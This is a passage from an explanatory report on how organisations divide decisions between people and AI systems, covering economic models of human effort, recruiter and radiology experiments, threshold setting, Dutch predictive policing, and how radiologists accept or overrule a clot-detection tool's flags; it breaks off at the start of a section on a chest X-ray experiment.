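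That result depends heavily on setting b at 1, which makes the human keen enough to always find out what the options are worth when working alone. If b is 0.5, the organisation gets 0.40 without an AI, and any AI improves on that. At E = 0.4, it gets 0.56 if the human decides and 0.544 if the AI does. The switch to AI authority still comes at two-thirds. So a weak AI under human control makes good sense where people weren't finding everything on their own, as in most workplaces.

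The paper also gives a simpler rule for this kind of effort cost, under which the AI should decide whenever αβ is no more than 1. Since neither α nor β can exceed 1, the AI would always decide, which contradicts the payoffs at E = 0.4. The rule is wrong because its derivation inverts the ratio of the two effort levels. The payoffs and the effort conditions are correct, and the figures above come directly from them.

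### Four kinds of AI

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems by who holds the decision right and by whether the organisation gains from making the system better.

A replacement AI is reliable enough to decide, and the organisation keeps improving it until it no longer needs the human. With an augmentation AI, the human decides. This suits a human who wants roughly what the organisation wants and who doesn't put in much less effort as the AI improves, so each improvement benefits the organisation.

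An unreliable AI has the right to decide, but the organisation deliberately keeps it worse than it could be, because the organisation needs an alert human for the cases the AI can't solve. In the worked example, the payoff under AI authority falls as E rises to 0.375. An organisation that couldn't get an AI above that level would do best with the worst one available, or none.

An antagonistic AI leaves the decision to the human but tends to recommend options the human dislikes, so the human works harder to avoid having to accept them. In an article for Stanford's business school, Miller (2020) reports Susan Athey's example of a hiring manager who prefers applicants like themselves. An AI trained on the manager's past choices copies the bias and keeps the manager happy. An unbiased AI may push the manager to read every application to argue for a favourite. The manager then puts in more effort,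 but some of it serves the bias the firm wanted to remove. If the firm lets the AI overrule the manager instead, the manager loses motivation.

The logic of the last two types is sound, but a hospital would struggle to defend them. It would have to tell a patient whose clot was missed that it had chosen a worse detector to keep its radiologists attentive.

### Whether people try less hard when the AI is better

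The best-known test is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had measured that ability, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked without AI. Others got AI recommendations that were correct about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or almost always, and were told which. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus.

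Recruiters without AI spent 20.2 seconds on each application. Those with the 75 per cent AI spent about 10 seconds longer, while those with the 85 per cent AI took about as long as those without AI. Dell'Acqua also found no significant difference between the groups in how often recruiters clicked to see more of an application.

The effect on accuracy was weak. Recruiters made the right yes-or-no decision 72.3 per cent of the time with no AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the published tables that the figure was about 75.4 per cent with the weaker AI and 74.4 per cent with the better one. The difference between the two AIs could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also took account of the recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker AI scored higher, and the difference was on the edge of statistical significance (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

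In the study, recruiters with the high-quality AI decided slightly better than those with no AI and didn't spend noticeably less time. Yet the study is often retold as showing that good AI makes people lazy, and Collins quotes a popular book which says that these recruiters decided worse than those with no AI. The weaker AI made people slow down, whereas the economic model predicts that any AI reduces effort. Collins also points out that the instructions for the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the percentage. They said that one AI had been performing "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had been performing "well" and made "some mistakes", and nobody can tell which words mattered.

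His main objection is that the 85 per cent AI would have done far better alone, because recruiters who overruled it brought the result down to 74 per cent. Recruiters with the near-perfect AI also overruled it too often. They followed it only about 85 per cent of the time, although they had read that it was right in more than 99 per cent of cases. Giving a system's output less weight than its accuracy warrants is called automation neglect, and it lowered these recruiters' accuracy more than any inattention did.

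A larger experiment found that people do put in less effort when they see an AI's estimate, but the drop was too small to matter much. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid 1,501 people to judge whether statements were true or false, and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. People spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the estimate was 100 per cent than when it was 50 per cent. In a second round with different people, showing the estimate reduced three measures of effort by 9 to 11 per cent compared with hiding it. Accuracy still rose, from 68.9 to 72.3 per cent. The information improved accuracy by more than the lost effort reduced it, so there was no reason to hide the estimate or make it vaguer.

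In the arrangement that did best, the AI decided alone when it put the probability of truth below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, and people decided the rest. This arrangement was 74.9 per cent accurate, against 73.3 per cent for the AI alone. Showing people the AI's estimate on the remaining cases made almost no difference. An organisation can therefore give the AI the decisions where its estimate is fairly certain and keep people for those where their effort helps, which makes the choice between human and AI authority less stark than a single value of E suggests.

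The experiment used GPT-4o, an old model now. When Agarwal and colleagues redid the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, people were still likely to beat the AI on 13.9 per cent of statements, but by so little that letting the AI make every decision would do almost as well. The participants were also members of the public checking facts drawn from Wikipedia, and they had less to add than a radiologist who can examine the patient or phone the ward.

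### Paying people to stay alert

If effort is the problem, an organisation could pay for more of it, but this gets more expensive as AI improves. Suppose a worker checks an AI's output and earns a bonus for each correct result. Checking more carefully raises the worker's pay only when the AI has made a mistake, so if the AI's error rate drops from 10 to 1 per cent, the bonus has to be ten times as large to motivate the same care. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that when pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as errors become rarer, and looks for payment rules that avoid this.

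The result builds on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says a rational firm might respond by delaying the move to better AI, choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures. It advises firms that do need oversight to reward it explicitly instead of relying on professional pride.

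Bonuses for accuracy may not reduce errors, even when errors are common. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which raters working without AI help were right 67.3 per cent of the time, and 68.9 per cent with a bonus, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among raters who had AI help, the bonus neither raised accuracy nor made them rely on the AI less when it was wrong.

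### When the assumptions fail

The model takes the organisation's goal as given. B is whatever the organisation wants, and the "best option" is the one that delivers the most of it. For the clot tool, somebody must already have decided how many false alarms are acceptable for each clot detected, and the model doesn't specify who that should be. Patients' interests count in the model only to the extent that the hospital treats them as its own.

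The model also assumes, in its basic form, that the AI either finds the best option or reports that it has failed to find one. Real systems make mistakes without warning. A human who steps in only when the AI reports failure will never look at the scan on which it missed a clot, so the model understates the danger of human inattention when the AI has authority. The antagonistic case does allow for bad recommendations, but there the human with the decision right can avoid them by working harder.

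In the model, only the human's effort changes, but people also respond to AI in other ways. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which people knew that the AI was 85 per cent accurate. Those who had been made more concerned about their image followed it 4.5 percentage points less often, and the answers they substituted were right only about a quarter of the time. Their effort was no different. In the fact-checking study, people mostly went wrong by trusting their own hunches too much. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16 per cent were false. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that professional radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight. Giving such people the right to decide may well make them more diligent, but it also gives them more chances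 to overrule the AI when it is right.

Finally, everyone in the model knows E. In practice, a supplier's test results may not hold on a hospital's own scanners, and staff form their own impressions of E, which can be wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) focuses on this misjudgement and argues that it affects where workers put their effort, and so whether a better AI improves the joint result.

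In the worked example, suppose the AI decides and its true E is 0.4, but the human believes it is 0.8. Effort falls to 0.2 and the payoff drops from 0.688 to 0.496. If the human decides, the same mistake lowers the payoff by less, from 0.72 to 0.64. Letting the human decide therefore gives some protection when staff overrate the AI. Underrating the AI can even help the organisation, because people who distrust a good AI keep looking. Dell'Acqua proves a similar result, but his proof depends on the assumption that anyone who makes the effort gets the right answer, and his recruiters plainly did not.

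An organisation that doesn't know E can start by giving the AI's recommendations little weight and adjust that weight as evidence comes in. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from an established process, which could be a human's judgment. If the AI would put 60 per cent of a fund into shares, the fund's usual method would put in 40 per cent, and the AI's weight is a quarter, the fund puts in 45 per cent. The weight rises or falls with the AI's record and with how much is at stake, while the AI's stated confidence has little effect.

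In simulations, Dixon compared this method with five simpler rules. It scored best when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a rule that quickly returned to the established process did better when the AI was persistently poor. Dixon's method had an advantage because the scores measured the same objective it is designed to maximise. Averaging also suits quantities, such as a share of a fund, much better than yes-or-no choices, such as whether to treat a patient for a clot. And the formula takes the established recommendation as given, so it leaves out the problem Athey and colleagues started from, which is that a recruiter has less reason to read an application carefully when their opinion counts for a quarter of the final score.

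## How technical staff settle questions of use when they build and explain systems

Athey and colleagues' model starts with an organisation that already knows what it wants. Somebody still has to turn that goal into software by choosing what the system predicts, whose answers it learns from, which mistakes matter most and what appears on the screen. Most of these choices look like technical details, and engineers and data scientists make many of them long before the professionals see the result. The builders of the hospital's clot tool have settled much of how anyone can use it before the radiologists argue about whether to trust it.

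### Choosing the target and the right answers

A system that learns from examples needs a target to predict. The clot tool's supplier could choose "any clot" or "a clot large enough to need treatment", and only a tool trained on the first target would flag clots too small to need treatment.

*The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives a recruitment example in which the training data list each candidate's education and experience and label the person a good candidate or not. "Good" might mean that the firm hired the person, that a manager later rated them highly, or that they stayed for five years. Whoever chooses the definition decides what sort of employee the firm wants, though the only record of that decision may be a column name in a spreadsheet.

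Someone also has to supply the labels. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large US hospital they call Urbanside, following 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, as the department assessed five AI tools. The developers of all five reported high accuracy, usually as an AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a tool scores a random case with the disease higher than a random case without it, so 1 is perfect. The managers then tested the tools on the hospital's own cases, and none of the five met their expectations.

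| Tool's task | Score the developers reported | Developers' ground truth | Ground truth in the hospital's test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours | 0.79 to 0.91, depending on the region (a measure similar to AUC) | One of four experts, corrected by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist | Went forward |
| Estimating a child's bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists | Went forward |
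| Sorting chest X-rays by urgency | 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the disease | Four radiologists | Consensus of two senior radiologists | Went forward |
| Finding cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies | Mostly one radiologist | Left unclear |
| Classifying breast lumps on ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies, or a diagnosis a year later | Mostly one radiologist | Left unclear |

The labels for the first three tools were the opinions of a few radiologists. An AUC measures agreement with the labels, so a high score meant only that the tool agreed with those radiologists. Further tests could do little to settle disagreements about bone age or tumour outlines. When the Urbanside managers displayed one of their own reference outlines of a tumour, they found it patchy and then described very different ways of drawing it. One wondered whether the profession's standard was any good. A manager testing the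 bone-age tool admitted she had no idea how good the experts were.

The two breast tools had the opposite problem. Their developers had used biopsies or later diagnoses, which are better evidence than opinion, while the hospital's tests relied mostly on a single radiologist. The disappointing results could therefore reflect the radiologist's mistakes as well as the tool's. A manager said that the mammogram tool and the radiologist had each been wrong in many cases.

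Lebovitz and colleagues emphasise that a label records an expert's answer ("know-what") but not the practices that produced it ("know-how"). Radiologists normally compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and the profession regards failing to do so as malpractice. In the study of the mammogram tool, however, radiologists saw only the current image, because the developers wanted them and the software to have the same information. This made the comparison even, but the hospital could learn little from it about how the tool would compare with radiologists at work.

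Changing a label can also change how a hospital uses a tool. Before testing the chest tool, the managers moved one condition, an enlarged heart, from "abnormal" to "normal". This was nominally a correction to the test data, but it changed how many patients the tool would send to the front of the queue, so in effect the managers were deciding who should wait.

### Pricing the two kinds of mistake

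Even with perfect labels, someone has to set the decision threshold. Let p be the probability that a scan shows a clot, C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed clot (a false negative). An alert is a mistake only if there is no clot, so raising one costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. Staying silent costs p × C_FN. The tool should raise an alert when the first amount is smaller:

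(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the two costs together gives:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed clot is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold for an alert is 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. If it is 5 times as bad, the threshold is 1/6, or about 16.7 per cent. With the same software, a scan with a 10 per cent probability of showing a clot would trigger an alert under the first ratio but not under the second.

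In the earlier illustration, a change that catches ten more clots but also causes 120 more false alarms is worth making only if a missed clot is more than 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

The formula assumes that the probabilities are right, so that one in ten of the scans rated at 10 per cent shows a clot. Engineers can check that. It also assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, which is doubtful on a busy night, when the fiftieth may lead a tired radiologist to dismiss a real alert that follows. But no measurement can determine how many times worse a missed clot is than a false alarm. A lawyer who expects claims only after missed clots will want a higher ratio than a radiologist who has to check every alert. Leaving the threshold at 50 per cent, a common default in classification software, is also a choice, because it treats a missed clot and a false alarm as equally harmful.

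Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner pointed out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should want more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

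Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do about it. The clot tool could show "10 per cent" and leave the decision to the radiologist. This is reasonable where somebody looks at every scan promptly, but it doesn't help with a queue, because the software has to order the scans before anyone reads them. Rudner had also anticipated the objection, and replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the probability is correct.

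Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She discussed a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of liver tissue. When a slide is borderline, a pathologist who worries more about missing a toxic effect has a reason to count a tumour. A radiologist who labels a faint shadow for a training set is in the same position. Jeffrey's solution then fails at an earlier point, because the tool learned its probabilities from labels that already reflect someone's view of which mistake is worse. Douglas's argument shows that values enter the work, but not whose values they should be.

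The person who sets a threshold may have little basis for choosing it. *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police* (Fest, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 21 people who work with data and algorithms in the Dutch police. Their work can include setting the score at which a person counts as low, medium or high risk. Twelve of them conceded that there was usually no benchmark for deciding whether a system was good enough. One described a dashboard that had to turn green before a system could go live. When asked how the team had chosen the threshold for green, the interviewee said that data scientists "just kinda make up" such things.

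### What reaches the screen

Designers also determine what radiologists respond to by choosing how a result appears. Urbanside's bone-age tool filled in a report template with its estimate, so a radiologist who disagreed had to change the text instead of writing it. The chest tool showed its result as a place in the queue.

Other people may also work between the software and those who act on its output. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports a 31-month study of such a group in the Dutch police. An earlier version of the study appears in Waardenburg's doctoral dissertation, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021).

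The police's own data scientists built the Crime Anticipation System, which divided the country into squares 125 metres across and predicted where and when crimes would occur. It covered burglary, car theft and other crimes that people report often, because a learning system needs plenty of data, which made seldom-reported crimes unlikely candidates. The developers also left out data about individuals to prevent profiling. Each week the system coloured in the riskiest squares on a map, and thresholds determined which squares appeared and how dark they were.

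Police managers relied on intelligence officers instead of looking at the map themselves. These officers were back-office staff who had previously looked up records on request and had little status. At first they only passed the predictions on, clicking through 168 time slots a week and typing the results into a long list that the managers found too vague to use.

The officers then tried to find out why a square had turned red, since the reason affected what the police should do. A patrol might help if there had been many burglaries in the area, but if the system was responding to signs of wealth, it might be better to advise residents about their locks. The data scientists gave them a list of variables but could not say which ones mattered for a given prediction. The officers worked out from police records that the system probably dated each burglary by the start of the period in which it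 could have happened. They suggested a better method, but the data scientists insisted that theirs was the only scientifically proven one.

The officers had more success with the managers, who wanted as little information as possible. The officers cut the list from an average of 28 time slots to five and from 56 places to two, removed predictions that made no sense to them, and added possible suspects from police files. Burglaries in the area fell by 47 per cent in a year, and the managers gave the algorithm much of the credit, although burglars may have stopped for other reasons.

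Eventually the intelligence officers stopped relying on the system. They used a simple Excel tool, with no learning algorithm, to find patterns, and based their advice on those patterns and their own judgement. They presented it on a single slide that gave no source, and the managers usually followed it without knowing that it no longer used the system's predictions. The managers still had formal authority over where to send patrols, but much of the real authority had passed to the intelligence officers, whose job was to explain the system's output.

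Police officers came to regard the predictions they received as objective. *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) describes two intelligence officers who chose unfamiliar locations over the usual ones because they thought patrols would get bored, which the slides would not have revealed. At one briefing, an intelligence officer had added a suspect to a prediction of public nuisance. Several police officers objected that the man was a much more serious criminal and that it was ridiculous to watch him for nuisance. The commander ended the discussion by saying that the intelligence department must have had a good reason. Another police officer said that neighbourhood officers, who used to draw up the list of local priorities, were subjective and had their own agendas, whereas the data might point to something else.

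Waardenburg attributes the intelligence officers' switch to the opacity of machine learning: people cannot see how it reaches its results. That explanation is hard to accept in full. The system used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results. With 47 variables, anyone who has the weights can list the ones that contributed most to a given red square, and one intelligence officer said that even a top three would help. Such a list would be a poor guide to the causes of crime, because many of the variables rise and fall together, but it could have shown whether past burglaries or the make-up of the neighbourhood had raised the score. A good deal of the opacity probably arose because the data scientists worked in another building and met the intelligence officers only about twice a year.

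### Discretion moves to the designers

Officials who deal directly with the public, such as police officers and benefits staff, have discretion, the freedom to decide individual cases within the rules. In 2002 Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that as computer systems take over such cases, discretion moves to the people who design and run the systems. A police officer who stops a speeding driver can let her off with a warning, but an automatic camera applies the same margin to every driver, and its designers set that margin.

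Fest and colleagues examined how the data staff who now have this discretion use it, and found that they had a lot. Managers often couldn't say what they wanted in technical terms, so the data staff proposed something and the managers agreed. Privacy officials and lawyers were available, but none of the interviewees remembered checking their reading of the rules with them before building it into a system. Most judged their work chiefly by whether its users were satisfied, and those users were usually police colleagues, not the citizens the systems might affect.

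The interviewees cared about privacy and fairness but gave reasons these were not quite their responsibility. About 85 per cent said that other people in the organisation shared the decisions or would catch mistakes. Twelve of the 21 felt less responsible while a system was officially an experiment. One remarked that machine learning decides what you get to see but doesn't make the decision. This accurately describes formal authority but leaves out most of the real authority, because an investigator can't pursue a case that never appears on the list.

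The shift has limits. The Dutch police used no system that made decisions without human control, and officers on the street kept plenty of discretion. About three-quarters of the interviewees also worked at least partly on tools meant mainly for other data staff, so some of them were far removed from any citizen. In the predictive policing case, the designers lost control too, and the discretion ended up with the intelligence officers, who were neither designers nor front-line staff.

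### Prompts and permissions

Each system in these field studies does one narrow task, and changing it takes an engineer. A large language model, which produces text, is usually already trained when an organisation gets it. Staff then shape its use with a prompt, the written instructions that accompany each request, and with permissions, which determine what data it can read and what actions it can take. Prompts and permissions serve much the same purpose as targets and thresholds in the narrower systems.

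Suppose the hospital uses a language model to sort messages from patients. The instruction "mark as urgent any message that could describe a clot" sets a low threshold. Changing "could describe" to "probably describes" raises it, and staff can make that change without writing down a probability or saying how much worse a missed clot is than a wasted call. If they test the model on a hundred old messages, whoever marked those messages as urgent or routine supplied the ground truth.

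A model's permissions determine how much is left for a person to do. If the model can only draft a reply, a nurse still decides whether to send it, but if it can book a scan, its decision stands unless someone steps in. One NZ's leaders settled their rule against pricing errors before choosing which steps to automate. If technical staff had set the permissions first, they would have had to guess how much a wrong price mattered. Permissions can also change later, as when the VA's Copilot Chat gained web search after the inspectors' review.

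Domain experts can read prompts, which is an advantage over the older methods. A nurse who couldn't interpret 47 statistical weights can see the word "probably" in a prompt and object to it. But reading the prompt won't tell her how the model behaves, because the same sentence can produce different results when the supplier releases a new version. She also needs test cases she trusts and the right to have the wording changed.

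### Where domain experts regained control

Refusing to take part worked badly for account managers at a telecommunications company. Data scientists there said they could predict what customers would do without any personal contact, which threatened the account managers because their income depended on their relationships with customers. According to Waardenburg and colleagues' summary of an early version of the research, the account managers refused to engage with the predictions, the conflict grew, and the company eventually laid some of them off. The full study, *Make Way for the Algorithms* (Pachidi and colleagues, 2021), gives a subtler account, in which the account managers pretended to go along with the new system while the data scientists promoted its benefits. The pretence made the system look more successful than it was, and the company eventually adopted it in earnest.

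*When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021), by Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, reports a two-year study of a large international organisation where developers were building a hiring system. The developers set out to exclude recruitment specialists' knowledge because they expected the data to reveal who would do well without the specialists' preconceptions. But the system also had to be useful to the people doing the hiring. As the two groups worked on it, each had to examine how it knew what it claimed to know, and the developers alternated between excluding the specialists' knowledge and including it. They ended up with a method that combined that knowledge with what the system learned from the data. The specialists also had a reason to cooperate. *Hiring algorithms* (2024), by the same researchers, reports that human resources staff saw the tool as a chance to raise their own standing.

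Experts should probably be involved early, but the evidence for this is thin. Marleen Huysman co-wrote the police, telecommunications and recruitment studies, so they share an approach to studying organisations. Because they track how people work, they are much better evidence of who gained control than of whether the company hired better people or the police prevented more crime.

Urbanside's radiologists were in a stronger position than the account managers or the recruiters because they ran the tests and could turn a tool down. They went ahead with the bone-age and tumour tools, where they thought their existing methods were weakest, and with the chest tool, where they could tolerate false alarms as long as it caught the urgent cases. So they didn't use their power simply to protect their own work. They could also decide what the hospital would count as abnormal, but they couldn't adjust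 the models themselves because US rules at the time required new regulatory approval for any change.

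## How doctors accept, ignore or overrule an AI system's findings

Once a hospital has installed an AI tool, its radiologists usually can't change how it works, but they decide how much it affects each report they sign. Researchers have studied these decisions by watching doctors at work, analysing hospital records and running experiments. Their findings differ on whether doctors trust AI too much or too little, partly because the same doctors can do both.

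### From the queue to the signed report

The hypothetical hospital's clot tool closely resembles a real one. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines software that a large US health system introduced at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. When a CT scan ordered for a suspected pulmonary embolism joins the queue, the software marks it as positive or negative. A positive scan moves to the top of the queue, and the radiologist sees a bright orange alert with a preview of the most suspicious image and a heat map of the suspicious area. A negative scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker.

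The radiologist scrolls through hundreds of images, looking for dark patches inside blood vessels that an injected dye should have turned white. She compares what she sees with the software's alert, dictates a report and signs it. Even if a trainee drafted it, the senior radiologist's signature makes the report final, whether or not it matches the software's finding.

The software's design suggests it was meant to sort the queue of scans, but it seldom did. For the typical radiologist, 99.7 per cent of alerts arrived after she had opened the scan, when its place in the queue no longer mattered. The alert instead served as a second opinion on a reading already under way, and she moved her cursor over the preview for only about a third of alerts. A committee that approved such a tool for sorting the queue would have approved a very different use from the one its doctors made of it.

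The six clinicians interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), including two radiologists, said that AI made suggestions while they made the final decision and answered for it. Bank staff in the same study, by contrast, had to explain loan decisions that software had already made. The clinicians do have formal authority, but whether they also keep real authority depends on what they do when the software's findings differ from their own.

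### Three departments at one hospital

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is based on ten months of watching 40 radiologists at Urbanside, the hospital whose managers had trouble testing AI tools. The chest department used a tool that circled possible lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer, on CT scans. The breast department's tool marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and the children's department's tool estimated bone age. Radiologists in all three departments formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result. The two differed in most cases, and none of the tools provided an explanation for its result.

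Only the chest radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses because of the tool. When it circled a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in and scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan. A white dot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, whereas one that ends abruptly may be a nodule. They also adjusted the contrast and looked for the spot on the patient's earlier scans. One radiologist rejected one of three unexpected circles and added the other two to his report. Another found that two circles marked normal bone. These checks let them judge a result without knowing how the tool had produced it.

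The checks took time, which the department was short of. A radiologist normally asks a colleague for a second opinion only when she is unsure, but the tool gave one on every scan, including the easy ones. The chest radiologists thought the checks were worth the time. When the results failed to load one afternoon, one of them messaged and then phoned a technician, put the scan aside while she waited, and finally, reluctantly, wrote her report. So a hospital that buys such a tool to save time may get slower, more careful readings. If its managers then press for speed, they will discourage the checks that make the tool useful.

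The breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes on each. They glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed most of them as scars or harmless calcium deposits. They also kept to their own view when they were worried about an area the tool had not marked, and one said that nobody could skip a biopsy just because the tool had marked nothing. This may have led to unnecessary follow-up. One patient had to come back for more images of an unmarked area, which the radiologist who read them judged benign. Without long-term records of patients' health, nobody could tell how often the tool had been right.

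The children's radiologists had been enthusiastic about their tool. They estimate bone age by matching an X-ray of the hand to a book of standard images, which show bones at one-year intervals of age. The tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, a precision that none of them could have justified. When they disagreed with it, they could only look at the X-ray and the book again, and they rarely changed their minds. The tool's developers had a way of showing which parts of the hand most influenced its estimate, but Urbanside had not installed it.

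Lebovitz and colleagues suggest several reasons why the chest radiologists made the effort. The tool eased a worry about missed nodules, the time pressure was less extreme than in the breast department, and a CT scan gives a doctor far more to examine than a single X-ray. The study covered only three departments, so it can't separate the effects of these reasons. Its findings do count against the simpler explanation that some doctors just like AI more, because all three departments welcomed new technology and junior and senior radiologists used the tools in similar ways.

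The paper also argues that the other two departments were close to automation, because the doctors did not relate the tool's results to their own knowledge. That would be right if they had copied the tool's answers, but at Urbanside they mostly ignored them, which is closer to having no tool at all. The study also didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show that the chest radiologists' extra work led to better diagnoses.

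### What a high rate of agreement means

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used hospital records to track 117,063 scans and the 389 radiologists who signed the reports, from 2012 to 2024. About 54,000 of the scans had an AI result. They concluded that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones: radiologists agreed with the software 97 per cent of the time when it found no clot and 84 per cent of the time when it flagged one.

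But two readers who never saw each other's work would produce much the same pattern, because most scans show no clot. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scans show a clot, and that the software and the radiologist each find 90 of them and raise 10 false alarms on the other 900. If their mistakes are unrelated, the radiologist will agree with about 81 per cent of the software's flags and 98 per cent of its negative results without seeing any of the software's results. The real figures are close to these, so they are weak evidence of how far the software influenced anyone.

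Radiologists rejected about 30 per cent of the software's flags in the first year and 12 per cent by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in 2 to 3 per cent of the scans that the software had passed as clear.

The radiologists may have learned from their patients' outcomes that the software is right more often than they had thought. Or they may have developed automation bias, giving the system's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, and stopped checking so carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals have an incentive to encourage agreement with the software, to avoid missed diagnoses and the resulting liability. A radiologist might then accept a flag she doubts.

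The rejection rate alone isn't enough to tell whether doctors are learning or biased. In an invented example, clot-detection software raises 100 flags a year, of which 88 are correct and 12 are false alarms.

| | First year | Second year, if doctors learned | Second year, if they checked less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clots accepted | 70 | 88 | 81 |
| False alarms accepted | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Flags rejected | 30 | 12 | 12 |

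Doctors who have learned reject 12 flags, all of them false alarms. Doctors who check less also reject 12, but they still miss seven real clots and now treat seven patients who don't have a clot.

To separate the two, researchers need to know which flags were right. A panel of specialists could reread a sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the flag or the original report. If radiologists were learning, acceptance would rise mainly for flags that marked real clots. The hospital could also withhold the flag on randomly chosen scans until the radiologist had recorded a first opinion. That would show how often the flag changed her mind and whether the change was for the better.

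Neither explanation fits well with the share of scans in which a clot was diagnosed. The software flagged about 11 per cent of scans, so if radiologists had started accepting another 18 of every 100 flags, that share should have risen by about two percentage points. The study found no discernible change, although the monthly figures varied between 7 and 14 per cent. Perhaps the flags became more accurate, or the sites that joined later had different patients. The supplier improved the interface during the study, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that the core of the software stayed the same.

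Of the patients scanned before the software arrived, 4.3 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 5.1 per cent of those scanned afterwards. The study describes the death rate as roughly unchanged. The later period included the Covid pandemic and a much larger share of emergency scans, so the comparison is a poor test of the software.

### Sceptics, believers and follow-up scans

Rates of agreement varied widely between doctors. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected almost no flags, while the most sceptical 5 per cent rejected about half or more. Some of that variation is due to chance, because some radiologists saw very few flags. In the quarter who read the fewest scans, the typical doctor read seven, which would produce about one flag. A doctor who sees only two flags and rejects one has a rejection rate of 50 per cent.

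Female doctors rejected 12 per cent of the software's flags and male doctors 18 per cent. Experience made no clear difference. Staff interviewed for *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024), a study of AI that checks feeding tubes on X-rays, had feared that junior doctors would lack the confidence to overrule it. The clot records don't support that fear, at least for doctors senior enough to sign reports. Doctors rejected slightly fewer flags at night than by day, perhaps because tiredness made them rely more on the software, but the difference could easily be chance.

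Agreement was highest among radiologists who moved the cursor over the preview for a moderate share of alerts (26 per cent). They agreed with 91 per cent of flags, while those who did so least often (8 per cent of alerts) and most often (45 per cent) both agreed with 81 per cent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least active skipped the alerts and relied on their own reading, while the most active examined the evidence and found reasons to reject flags. If so, a doctor who behaves like Urbanside's breast radiologists and one who behaves like its chest radiologists can reject the same share of flags. Another possible explanation is that doctors look more often at flags they already doubt.

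Follow-up scans offer a rough check on whether the radiologist or the software was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged, both found no clot in 54 per cent of follow-ups. In 31 per cent, the radiologist again diagnosed a clot that the software did not flag. Where the software had flagged a clot and the radiologist had rejected the finding, both found no clot in 65 per cent of follow-ups and both found one in 31 per cent.

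These percentages imply only about 48 patients in whom only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot, and 26 whose flag the radiologist had rejected. A follow-up scan is also weak evidence about the earlier one. Patients with a diagnosed clot usually get blood-thinning drugs, so a real clot may have gone by the next scan, and a patient whose flag was rejected may have developed a new one. Still, 31 per cent of the 26 is eight people, some of whom may have gone home with an untreated clot. The specialist panel would do well to start with their first scans.

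### Why a more accurate AI did not help

The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues had an agreed answer for every case, which the hospital records lack. The answers came from five experienced chest specialists, so "accuracy" here means agreement with their combined opinion. The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability that each patient had a given condition. They saw some X-rays alone and others with an AI's estimate, the patient's clinical history, or both.

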